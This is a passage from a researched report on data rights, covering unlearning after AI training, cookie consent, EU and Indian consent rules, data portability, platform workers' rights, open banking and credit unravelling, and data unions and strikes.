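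The companies appealed. Knobloch's *Meta, X and LinkedIn defend themselves against Italy's tax demands* cites a Reuters report that Italy had always settled such claims against technology companies before. A full trial could take up to ten years, according to TechRepublic's *Meta 'Strongly Disagrees' That It Owes Italy $1.03B in Taxes*.

The EU's VAT Committee, whose advice isn't binding, took the opposite view in 2018. The International Bar Association's *Internet services in exchange for user data* explains that VAT requires a direct link between the service and what the customer gives for it. A social network gives Ana the same account whether she posts every day or never, so there is no direct link. Italy asked the committee to reconsider, and the Commission published a working paper on the question in November 2025. VATupdate reports that the committee kept to its 2018 view but accepted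 that VAT might apply where a platform restricts some functions according to what the user lets it do with their data.

This exception leaves platforms in an awkward position. The more the service depends on Ana's consent, the more her data look like payment and the less free her consent is. If Meta gave everyone the same service whatever they answered, it would have a good defence against both the privacy regulators and the tax authority, but Ana would no longer be paying for the service with her data.

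Paying people money for their data avoids part of this problem. Ana could use the map on the same terms as everyone else and earn a little extra if she let the company reuse her trips. Her consent would be reasonably free as long as the payment was small, as it would be on current estimates of what her data would earn.

### What withdrawal can undo after training

If Ana withdraws permission to use her party photo, the social network can delete it in seconds. But an image-recognition model trained on the photo contains no separate record of it to delete, so the only certain remedy is to retrain the model without it.

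In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues showed how to make retraining faster. Their method splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers by vote. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. This was 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times faster on ImageNet, a much harder image collection. Each model is also trained on less data, which can make it less accurate.

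Other methods, known as unlearning, aim to make a finished model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The results so far are discouraging. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, trained language models on questions and answers about their lives, and tried to make the models forget some of the authors. None of the methods they tested produced a model that behaved like one that had never seen those authors.

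Information that seems to be gone may also come back. In another 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning that aimed to preserve their other abilities. The models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the models' internal numbers, a common way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts from the same set. These experiments used models much smaller than today's largest, and newer methods may do better. But they suggest that a firm can't conclude the information is gone just because its model has stopped giving the answers.

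Regulators can order a firm to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to destroy the models it had built from users' photos, after the company misled people about its use of face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. The EDPB said in December 2024 that European authorities could order similar measures when training broke the law, and that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. But if Ana's consent was valid at the time of training, withdrawing it later doesn't make the training unlawful. She could have a claim, though, if the model can reproduce her photo, because the firm would then still hold personal data about her.

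A firm can also limit the problem in advance by training with differential privacy, which caps how much any one example can change the model. This lowers the model's quality. VaultGemma, a small language model that Google trained this way and released in September 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The cap would also undermine any wage for data, because if no single photo can noticeably change the model, no photographer can have a marginal value noticeably above zero.

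In practice, withdrawing consent mainly affects the next version of a model. That may be enough for traffic forecasts, but Ana's decision about a photo has much more effect before the network trains on it than afterwards.

### Whether individual consent works

Cookie notices are the largest trial of individual consent so far, and small details of their design greatly affect how people respond. Christine Utz and colleagues tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website in 2019. More people accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to choose by category or company. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to all third-party tracking if notices asked about each purpose separately and left everything off by default.

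Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent notices on 680 British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small, but its results fit the German ones. If one button can make this much difference, a firm's consent rate mostly reflects how it designed the notice.

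People's stated views on privacy are also a poor guide to what they will accept in exchange for it. In a 2017 study, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked more than 3,000 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza. The offer made students more willing to give real addresses, even if they had said that they cared about privacy. The students may have cared less about their friends' data than about their own, so the study doesn't prove that people don't mean what they say about privacy, though it is often read that way.

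What people will accept also depends on what they start with. In a study published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at an American mall a gift card and offered to swap it for another. One card was anonymous and worth $10, while the other was worth $12 but linked purchases to the shopper's name. Among shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it. Among those who started with the $12 card, only about 10% gave up $2 to become anonymous. Ana is like the second group, because firms already have her data. She gives away more for nothing, but that doesn't tell us what she would charge if she started with control over her data.

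The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, changed what firms could see. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites and found that it could observe 12.5% fewer visitors after the law took effect. It could follow the remaining visitors for longer, probably because some of those who opted out had previously deleted their cookies and kept reappearing as new people. Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver found that recorded page views and sales to EU users fell by about 12% at more than 1,000 firms, partly because the firms could no longer record some activity.

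The same law also had effects that contributors may not have wanted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites initially cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and dropped small ones more often, which raised market concentration by 17%, although both changes faded by the end of 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps entering the store. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms. None of these studies measures how much people valued the extra privacy, so they can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

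Even well-designed notices take time to read. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Meyer (2023), in *Be Careful What You Wish Measure (For)*, notes that many scholars now consider individual consent too narrow and ultimately meaningless.

### Consent managers and browser signals

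One way to reduce the burden is to put all of a person's permissions in one place. India's Account Aggregators, which have operated since 2021 under the central bank's supervision, do this for financial records. If Ana lived in India and wanted a cheaper loan, the rival lender would send a request through an aggregator, stating which records it wanted, why and for how long. Once she approved it in an app, her bank would send the records, encrypted so that the aggregator couldn't read them. She could cancel the permission later.

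India's data protection law extends the idea to other personal data through registered consent managers. The government published the rules in November 2025, and the part on consent managers was due to take effect a year later. A manager must be an Indian company, must not be able to read the data it passes on, and must keep records of the permissions people give, refuse and withdraw.

The other approach is to let people state a preference once, in a form that software can read. People can set their browser to send the Global Privacy Control signal, which tells every website they visit not to sell or share their data. Websites must obey it in California and some other US states but can ignore it in the EU, as Khoshbakht (2026) explains. California fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 in a case that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027, the state will require browsers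 to offer such a signal.

The Commission wanted a similar system for Europe, in which people would have set their choices once in a browser or digital wallet and websites would have had to respect them (PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*). The consumer group BEUC (2026) called it one of the few parts of the Commission's package that made life simpler for consumers. Advertisers objected, and IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* argued that a central setting would stop websites explaining why they ask for data in return for free services, and would hurt small publishers most. The privacy group noyb replied that people could still have agreed to tracking on particular sites (CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners*).

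| Requirement | Consent manager | Browser signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Names the purpose** | Yes, in each request | Only in broad terms |
| **Covers each new use** | Needs a new request | Covers future visits automatically |
| **Refusable without losing the service** | Not if a lender insists on seeing the records | Depends on the law |
| **Revocable** | Yes, for future transfers | Yes, by changing the setting |
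| **Travels with the data** | Keeps a record, but can't control copies | No, it reaches only the website visited |

A consent manager suits occasional, important decisions, such as showing a loan record to a new bank, while a browser signal is better for frequent, individually minor ones and works best for refusing. Neither helps much with data that a firm has already copied or used for training. Meyer describes a more ambitious design in which people keep their data in personal stores and apps ask for access, so that people can decide at a convenient moment instead of when a notice interrupts them. But Meyer doubts that granting access is enough, because it gives people no part in deciding what firms do with data.

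### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed its browser signal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. EU governments agreed their own version on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. They removed the signal. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that they would instead exempt six purposes from cookie consent, including security and a site's own anonymous visitor counts. Sites would have to let users refuse with one click, and couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The one-click rule would outlaw the design that raised consent most in the British experiment.

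Two other changes would weaken Ana's say over AI training. The governments' text would amend the GDPR to say that firms may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI models. Many already do, but lawyers dispute whether this is lawful. Ana could still object, though this would achieve little once the model is finished. The text would also add an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't work out whom they describe. The AI developer could then receive Ana's loan record under a code and have no duty to ask her or to act if she withdrew consent.

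*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to see their data to defend their rights as workers. The governments' version would make it easier for firms to refuse data requests they consider unfounded or excessive. A courier who asked how the delivery company used location data to set schedules might then find it harder to get an answer.

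None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' version, Germany mainly on grounds other than privacy. It wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and thought three months was long enough before a site could ask again (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can start only after that. National governments would then have 24 months to write the cookie rules into their laws, so German websites may not have to observe the four-month wait until 2029 or later.

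## What moving data between services would require

Ana can refuse a firm's terms more easily if she can take her business elsewhere, and the same is true of workers. German employees have a statutory right to a written reference when they leave a job, and they can insist that it cover how well they worked. A courier who works through an app usually gets no such reference. Another platform would want to see the courier's rating and delivery record, which are stored in the old platform's database.

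Suppose a platform pays an experienced courier 15 euros an hour. A rival pays its own established couriers the same, but pays newcomers 11 euros for their first 12 weeks. At 40 hours a week, switching would cost the courier 1,920 euros. Over a year of 48 working weeks, that is one euro an hour, so the first platform could cut its rate to just above 14 euros without making it worthwhile to leave within that year. If the rival accepted the courier's old rating and paid 15 euros from the start, the courier could respond to the same cut by leaving at once for higher pay. Being able to transfer the rating would therefore give the courier bargaining power without anyone having to work out what the data are worth.

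Portability does much less to control reuse, because moving data means copying them. If Ana sends her trips to a competing map app, the first company still has them, and two companies can now reuse them. She would have to ask the first company separately to erase its copy.

### What Ana can move

Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can request data about themselves that they "provided" to a firm, if the firm processes the data by computer on the basis of consent or a contract. The firm normally has a month to supply the data free of charge in a machine-readable format. It must also send them directly to another firm if that is technically feasible.

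Regulators count observed data as provided by the person, so Ana's trips qualify. But Article 20 applies only if the firm processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract, and the firm chooses its own legal ground. If the map company relies on legitimate interests to keep her old trips, Article 20 doesn't cover them. SCHUFA also relies mainly on legitimate interests, so Ana can't use Article 20 to have the bureau send a lender her payment entries, let alone her score. She can see the score and show a copy to a landlord, because the separate right of access also covers inferred data.

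The Digital Markets Act goes further than Article 20 for the largest platforms. It covers data that a person's activity generates as well as data they provide, whatever the firm's legal ground for processing it, and it requires continuous, real-time access. If Ana's map app were Google Maps, which the Commission has designated under the Act, a competitor could receive each new trip as she made it, instead of only an occasional download under Article 20.

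This still wouldn't help her leave a social network that all her friends use. She can take the party photo and her tags, but the new network isn't allowed to use her friends' names for its own purposes. She could keep in touch with them only if the two services exchanged messages, which the Act requires of WhatsApp and Messenger but not of social feeds.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars and thermostats. The user, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases the product, can obtain the readings it records and have the manufacturer pass them to someone else, such as an independent garage. The garage may use them only for the purposes it agreed with the user, and the manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal readings. These are unusually strong limits on reuse. But if a courier drives the delivery company's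 van, the company is the user and holds these rights, even though the courier's driving produced the readings.

Open banking is the oldest working version of the idea. Under EU payment rules that took effect in 2018, a bank must let a licensed firm read a customer's payment account if the customer agrees. The rules cover current accounts but not loans, though a rival lender could still see Ana's loan instalments leaving her current account each month, which tells it most of what it wants to know. In 2023 the Commission proposed extending access to loans, savings and other financial products.

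| Ana's data | Kind | Can she have them moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Details on her loan application | Volunteered | Yes, from the bank |
| Party photo and tags | Volunteered | Yes, with limits on what the new network does with her friends' data |
| Trips with the map app | Observed | Yes, if the company relies on consent or a contract, or is a gatekeeper |
| Loan instalments | Observed | Yes, from the bank or through open banking, but not from the credit bureau |
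| Credit score | Inferred | No, though she can see it and show it to others |
| The map company's guess about where she works | Inferred | No, though she can ask to see it |

The gap matters because the next firm would often be interested in the first firm's inferences. One argument for leaving the gap is that the first firm did the work of inferring, and a competitor could otherwise take the result for free. That argument is weaker for a score, which affects Ana whether or not she can move it.

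### From a download to a transfer

In the first year of the GDPR, Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 portability requests to a wide range of organisations. The replies came in many file formats, some of which didn't meet the legal requirements, and some organisations confused portability with other rights.

Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues later examined 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany. They treated a transfer as two steps, export from one service and import into another. The most visited services exported more data than smaller ones and offered more ways to import it. One would expect the opposite if large firms were guarding their data. But a large export does a firm little harm if hardly anyone can use the file, and Syrmoudis and colleagues think large firms could be generous because no infrastructure existed for sending data directly to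 a rival.

Personal data stores are meant to supply the missing step. In Solid, a project led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, Ana could keep her data in an online "pod" and let each new app read it there, without moving anything. This works well for documents she can deposit once, such as a diploma or a bank statement. It works less well for her trips, because the map company records them on its own servers before a pod could receive them. An app that has read a pod can also keep a copy of what it read.

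Ana might be able to prove her repayment history without moving the records. By the end of 2026, EU governments must offer residents a digital identity wallet, which holds signed statements, such as a driving licence, and lets people show only part of them. A bank could issue a statement that Ana had paid 36 instalments on time, and a new lender could check the signature without seeing the rest of her account. However, no law requires the bank to issue such a statement.

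### Couriers' ratings and the Platform Work Directive

The laws closest to the labour idea protect people whom platforms pay. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers couriers, drivers and others who work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

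Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive gives people who do platform work a right to move the personal data "generated through their performance of work", including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and, on request, send the data directly to a third party, which can be a competing platform. Article 20 of the GDPR covers only data that a person "provided", and it is doubtful whether that includes a customer's review of a courier. The directive removes this doubt because its test is whether the courier's work generated the data. This is the closest European law comes to the idea that doing work gives people rights over the data it generates.

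The duty falls only on the platform that holds the data, so a rival doesn't have to display an imported rating or put the courier on the higher rate. Customers may not care about the rating either. In an online experiment published in 2020, Timm Teubner, Marc Adam and Florian Hawlitschek found that ratings from one platform can build trust on another, but only if the two platforms are a good match. With a poor match, even an excellent imported rating could do harm. A courier's record would probably help more on another delivery app than on one for babysitters.

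The directive also treats consent differently from the rest of European privacy law. According to its preamble, people doing platform work often can't refuse or withdraw consent without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on it. The directive instead bans certain uses outright. A platform's automated systems may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike. Ana has no comparable list of banned uses to protect her, and the map company can ask her to agree to almost anything.

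Losing an account can also mean losing the record. Under the directive, only a human being may decide to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. It must also answer a request for review within two weeks, though the review procedure doesn't cover people who count as business users under another EU law. Most of the data rules protect the self-employed as well as employees, which shows that lawmakers can give people labour-style rights over data without first deciding that they are employees. But the directive gives nobody a share of what a platform earns from location traces, and it doesn't let couriers veto the use of those traces to train route-planning software.

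Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reported a final count of four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

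A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law adopts it, so a courier in Ana's city can't yet demand that a platform send ratings to a competitor. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay in adopting a law protecting whistleblowers.

### The new international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions according to De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) and 38 according to Littler's *ILO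 Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, which lists the United States among the opponents.

Article 16 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to ensure that platforms process workers' data for the legitimate purpose for which they collected them. Platforms may not process the data further in ways that conflict with the rights in the Convention. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, gives the example of a platform searching its data for union organisers. Workers can ask to see their data and have them corrected or erased, but they have no right to portability. In a country that ratifies the Convention, a courier could ask to see an old rating but couldn't insist that the platform send it to a rival.

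A month before the vote, Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) asked for a right of access, which the draft lacked and the final text contains. They also asked for binding rules against specific practices, such as collecting data through off-duty workers' devices. The Convention has only the general rule about purposes, so the European directive is stricter on this point.

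The Convention will come into force a year after two countries have ratified it, and will bind only the countries that ratify it. These countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are substantial special problems. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could try to use this protection to withhold the workings of its rating system, although De Stefano argues that it can't justify hiding information workers need to use their rights.

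Both laws cover paid image labellers who find work through a platform, since they apply to online work as well as work on the street. They don't cover Ana, because nobody pays her for her trips or tags. A law that treated all contributors as workers would have to drop the payment condition and find another way to decide whose data it covers.

### What open banking has changed

The best evidence that portability changes outcomes comes from lending, where a payment history helps a lender judge a borrower it doesn't know. Tania Babina and colleagues found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies, and that venture capital investment in financial technology firms rose by roughly half afterwards. In British data, the policy helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small businesses form relationships with new lenders. The rise in investment may not be entirely due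 to open banking, because countries that adopt such a policy may already have a promising financial technology industry.

Rachel Nam's study of loan applications to a large German online lender is closer to Ana's case. Applicants who chose to share their bank account data were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest. The increase in approvals was largest for people with low credit scores, and the drop in interest rates was largest for people with high scores. If the rival lender treats Ana the same way, she should expect a cheaper loan instead of a better chance of getting one. Because applicants chose whether to share, some of the difference may be due to other ways in which those who shared differed from those who didn't.

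### Uruguay's credit records

Vallarino tries to estimate what wider sharing of good repayment records would do for a whole country by comparing three regimes for Uruguay. In the first, lenders see only negative records. In the second, the credit bureau Equifax adds positive information through a score called Score+, which rewards a year of regular repayment and using less than 30% of available credit. The third is a hypothetical open system in which lenders can see everyone's good behaviour.

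| | Negative records only | Score+ | Full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interest rate | 58.7% | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| Interest payments as a share of income | 11.8% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Households whose score improves | n/a | 35.4% | 100% |
| Poverty rate, in one set of results | 9.2% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Poverty rate, in another set | 16.1% | 15.3% | 14.0% |

These results come from a simulation, not from the rates lenders charged. Vallarino took Uruguay's 2021 household survey, gave each household a visibility score based on its reported characteristics, and assigned interest rates accordingly. For Score+, the simulation cut rates by 15% to 30%, a range based on estimates from lenders' data. If a household owes a fifth of its yearly income at 60% interest, for example, interest takes 12% of its income. Cutting the rate by a quarter, to 45%, reduces that to 9%. Some households close to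 the poverty line then rise above it, but this result depends on the assumed cut, and the study can't show whether lenders would make it.

In a statistical check, Vallarino finds that interest payments fell by 1.9 percentage points of income for the affected households. The check can't confirm this drop because the simulation calculated the payments from the assigned rates. Vallarino also reports that poverty fell by 0.8 percentage points compared with a statistical stand-in for Uruguay, the same drop as in the simulation. That comparison depends on other figures because the household survey covers only one year.

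The results also contradict each other in places. The two starting poverty rates differ by almost seven percentage points. One passage reports that Score+ spreads the burden of interest more equally, with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falling from 0.319 to 0.276, but another concludes that the burden becomes more unequal. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain, even if one accepts the assumptions.

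The pattern across income groups is more plausible. Households in the third to sixth tenths of the income distribution gain most. The poorest fifth barely gain, probably because they have no formal credit or too little recorded behaviour to reward. For example, someone who has always borrowed from relatives has no good credit record to share.

The simulation leaves out the right over reuse that Vallarino draws from the data-as-labour proposal. Under Score+ the bureau adds the information, and in the open system nobody can refuse. The study therefore supports letting good records circulate, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if borrowers could refuse.

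### When keeping a record private looks suspicious

The simulation also leaves interest rates unchanged for households that don't qualify for a cut. In a real market, lenders would probably charge them more. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow 10,000 euros for a year. Eighty are reliable, with a 2% chance of defaulting, and 20 are risky, with a 12% chance. Lenders borrow at 3%, lose everything when a borrower defaults and compete until they make no profit. If they can't tell the two groups apart, they face an average default risk of 4% and charge everyone 7.3%.

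A reliable borrower who proves it pays 5.1%. As more of them share their records, the people left behind become riskier on average:

| Reliable borrowers who share | Rate for those who share | Rate for everyone else | Extra cost to a reliable borrower of not sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5.1% | 7.3% | €220 |
| 40 | 5.1% | 8.8% | €370 |
| 70 | 5.1% | 12.8% | €770 |
| All 80 | 5.1% | 17.0% | €1,190 |

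At first, keeping her account private would cost Ana a discount of about 220 euros. Once 70 others have shared, it costs her 770 euros, although her finances have not changed. Economists call this unravelling, because each person who discloses makes those who still haven't look worse. A person who needs the loan will hardly feel that sharing is voluntary, even if it is legally voluntary.

In this example, risky borrowers pay for most of what reliable borrowers save. Sharing data does more than redistribute money if it brings in people who would borrow at 5.1% but not at 7.3%, or people whom lenders used to turn away. Vallarino has this case in mind for Uruguay.

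In Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou's model of open banking, if shared data make new lenders too much better than banks at judging borrowers, competition weakens and every borrower can end up worse off. Letting people refuse to share their data doesn't prevent this, because lenders draw conclusions from the refusal. Babina and colleagues' model predicts better outcomes overall, but also higher prices for people who are costly to lend to or who value their privacy.

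Unravelling may not go as far in practice as in theory. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Nam found that riskier borrowers were more willing to share their account data, perhaps because they had more to gain from showing more than a bad credit score. If so, a German lender has less reason to treat an applicant's refusal as a sign of risk. That could change as sharing becomes routine, and a professional lender with thousands of past loans can measure how well refusal predicts default.

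One remedy is to stop lenders from using certain information, so that nobody gains by offering it. EU consumer credit rules that were due to apply from 20 November 2026 bar lenders from judging borrowers by data from social networks or by sensitive data such as health records, so Ana's party photo can't count for or against her.

A ban on using repayment records would be harder to justify, because it would hurt people who pay on time and have little else to show lenders. In 2012 Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people. Andres Liberman and colleagues found that borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer to lenders and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people with short credit histories who had never defaulted.

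## Bargaining collectively over data

Ana may pay more for a loan if she keeps her repayment record private, while the lender loses almost nothing without it. People who refuse to use a technology company's services face the same imbalance. In 2019 the journalist Kashmir Hill spent six weeks cutting five technology giants out of her life. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), she was miserable and struggled with basic digital tasks, while the companies noticed nothing.

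Data unions are meant to change this by having many people refuse together. How much that would help depends on how quickly the gains from extra data level off. Suppose again that personal data bring in a fifth of Meta's advertising revenue and that the gains level off as in Jones and Tonetti's example. Meta would then lose the following if people withheld their data together but went on seeing its adverts:

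| Who withholds their data | Revenue Meta loses per year | Loss per person withholding |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.66 | $0.66 |
| 10% of users | $250 million | $0.69 |
| 50% of users | $1.6 billion | $0.89 |
| 90% of users | $5.1 billion | $1.57 |
| Everyone | $39 billion | $11 |

Half of Meta's users, about 1.8 billion people, could threaten less than 1% of its advertising revenue. Most of a data union's power would come from the last few people to join, who are the hardest to recruit. With the steeper curves that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report for language models, half the users could threaten $7 billion to $11.5 billion, enough for a company to take seriously.

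### What a data union would do

Suppose most drivers in Ana's city joined a union and let it decide who may reuse their trip data. The union could offer the map company a single licence, for a monthly fee, that allows it to forecast traffic but not to pass the data to insurers. The union would check that each member was a real driver with only one account, so the company could trust the data. It would then divide the fee by rules the members had voted on, perhaps paying more for trips on quiet roads. If the company broke the contract or refused to renew it, all members would switch off location sharing on the same day.

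If drivers withheld their data from a traffic app, the strike would affect the company that morning, because traffic forecasts need constant new readings. But the strikers might lose live traffic information themselves, while drivers who never joined would benefit from any better terms the union won. Labour unions have the same problem with workers who don't pay dues, but they can at least talk to everyone at one workplace, whereas drivers who use the same app don't know who the others are.

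### What happens when users withdraw their data

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated a strike against a film recommendation service. They used two public sets of ratings from the website MovieLens, one with a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million. They removed some of the users, retrained the recommendation program on the rest and tested it on ratings it hadn't seen. For each person who had given at least four stars to ten of the test films, they counted how many of those films were in the program's top ten for that person.

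In the simulated data strike, people deleted their ratings but kept using the service, which then ranked films for them by average rating. In the boycott, they also stopped using the service, so all their favourites counted as misses. In the smaller collection, the program found 77.4% of favourites when it had everyone's data. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, and a boycott by the same share lowered it to 53.9%.

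The strike did more damage than is apparent from these figures. MovieLens users mostly rate films they like, so even an unpersonalised list ranked by average rating finds about 76% of favourites. The strike therefore removed half of the improvement that personalisation had made over that list, and a strike by 37.5% of users would have reduced the service's accuracy to that of a method from 1999. Netflix has credited personalisation with about $1 billion in revenue.

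In the larger collection, a strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit, and most of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. People who hadn't joined lost only 4.2% of their benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller collection. It would have taken a strike by 77% of users to raise their loss to 25.4%. The largest companies have far more data than either collection contains, so their other customers might hardly notice a strike.

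Strikes by similar people had a more concentrated effect. When half the women in the smaller collection went on strike, the program's results fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When horror fans went on strike, the drop was about seven times as large for other horror fans as for everyone else. This could help a competing film site win over horror fans, but the strikers would mainly harm people like themselves. The effects are also small, and a strike by artists slightly improved the recommendations for other artists instead of worsening them.

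Vincent and colleagues call a 30% strike realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a company or bought from one for political reasons. But those surveys counted anyone who had ever done so, and getting 30% of one company's customers to act together is much harder. A 30% strike at Netflix would have required about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz.

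### Moving data to a rival

Users can also put pressure on a company by giving copies of their data to its competitor. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulates a large company with all the data and a small one with almost none, and measures how far contributed data helps the small company catch up. For example, if guessing is right 50% of the time, the large company's program 100% and the small company's 70%, the small company has closed 40% of the gap between guessing and the large company's program.

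They repeated this for four tasks, with these results:

| Task | Users needed to close half the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Recognising objects in photos | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The small company gains quickly because early data add the most. When a 30% group also deleted its data from the large company, it closed at most another five percentage points of the gap. Under European portability rules, Ana could give her data to a new map app and keep using the old one.

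The figures for films and Pinterest describe how well the small company served the people who had given it data. When Vincent and Hecht tested the two programs on everyone, including newcomers, the programs improved only in proportion to the share of users who had joined, because a program can't personalise results for someone it knows nothing about. The tactic also needs a competitor worth supporting, so it is least useful against a monopolist.

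### Whether the results apply to current AI models

Chatbots are harder to pressure with a data strike than film recommenders. A recommender needs a person's own ratings to serve that person well, but a chatbot learns most of what it knows from text that other people wrote. If Ana stopped her conversations from being used for training, the chatbot would still answer her questions. Vincent and other researchers also note in *Data Leverage* (2020) that a strike in which people delete their data depends on rules that force companies to retrain or delete their models, which current rules rarely do.

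Vincent and Hecht warned that very large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, may be too expensive to retrain repeatedly to simulate a data strike. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on small language models, training them with and without websites that had asked AI developers not to crawl them. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made them worse at biomedicine. Far larger models might respond differently, but the result suggests that a strike by the general public would achieve little, while people with specialised or unpublished material have some bargaining power.

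*Data Leverage* also discusses data poisoning, in which users deliberately supply misleading data, but this can harm other people who rely on the product.

### A union compared with break-ups and forced sharing

A data union might help users even if it never went on strike. Cong and Mayer's *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (2023) models two competing platforms that collect data from users now and use it to improve their services later. Each user is too small to affect the outcome and so ignores that sharing data improves the service for other people, can strengthen one platform against the other, and changes how much the platforms invest in collecting data.

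This can lead platforms to collect too little data. Suppose data from all users would make a service worth 60 euros more to each of them. Two platforms with half the users each could then make their services worth 30 euros more to each user. In the model, each would also cut its initial price by 40 euros, because gaining users now would bring higher profits later. Each user would therefore gain 70 euros, minus their loss of privacy. But a platform would earn only 20 euros from each user's data, since competition limits what it can charge for a better service. If users wanted 40 euros for the loss of privacy, neither platform would collect data, although each user would be 30 euros better off if both did.

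The union solves this by using membership fees to reward members for sharing, so platforms can pay them less and still get the data. On average, members get back what they pay in fees, but each now has a reason to share.

The opposite problem arises when one platform is much better than the other at using data. Its lead grows as people share their data, and the platform eventually raises its prices. The union then charges members for sharing, which slows the leader down. Cong and Mayer also describe a version in which a trust collects the data and sells it to the platforms at a price the trust sets.

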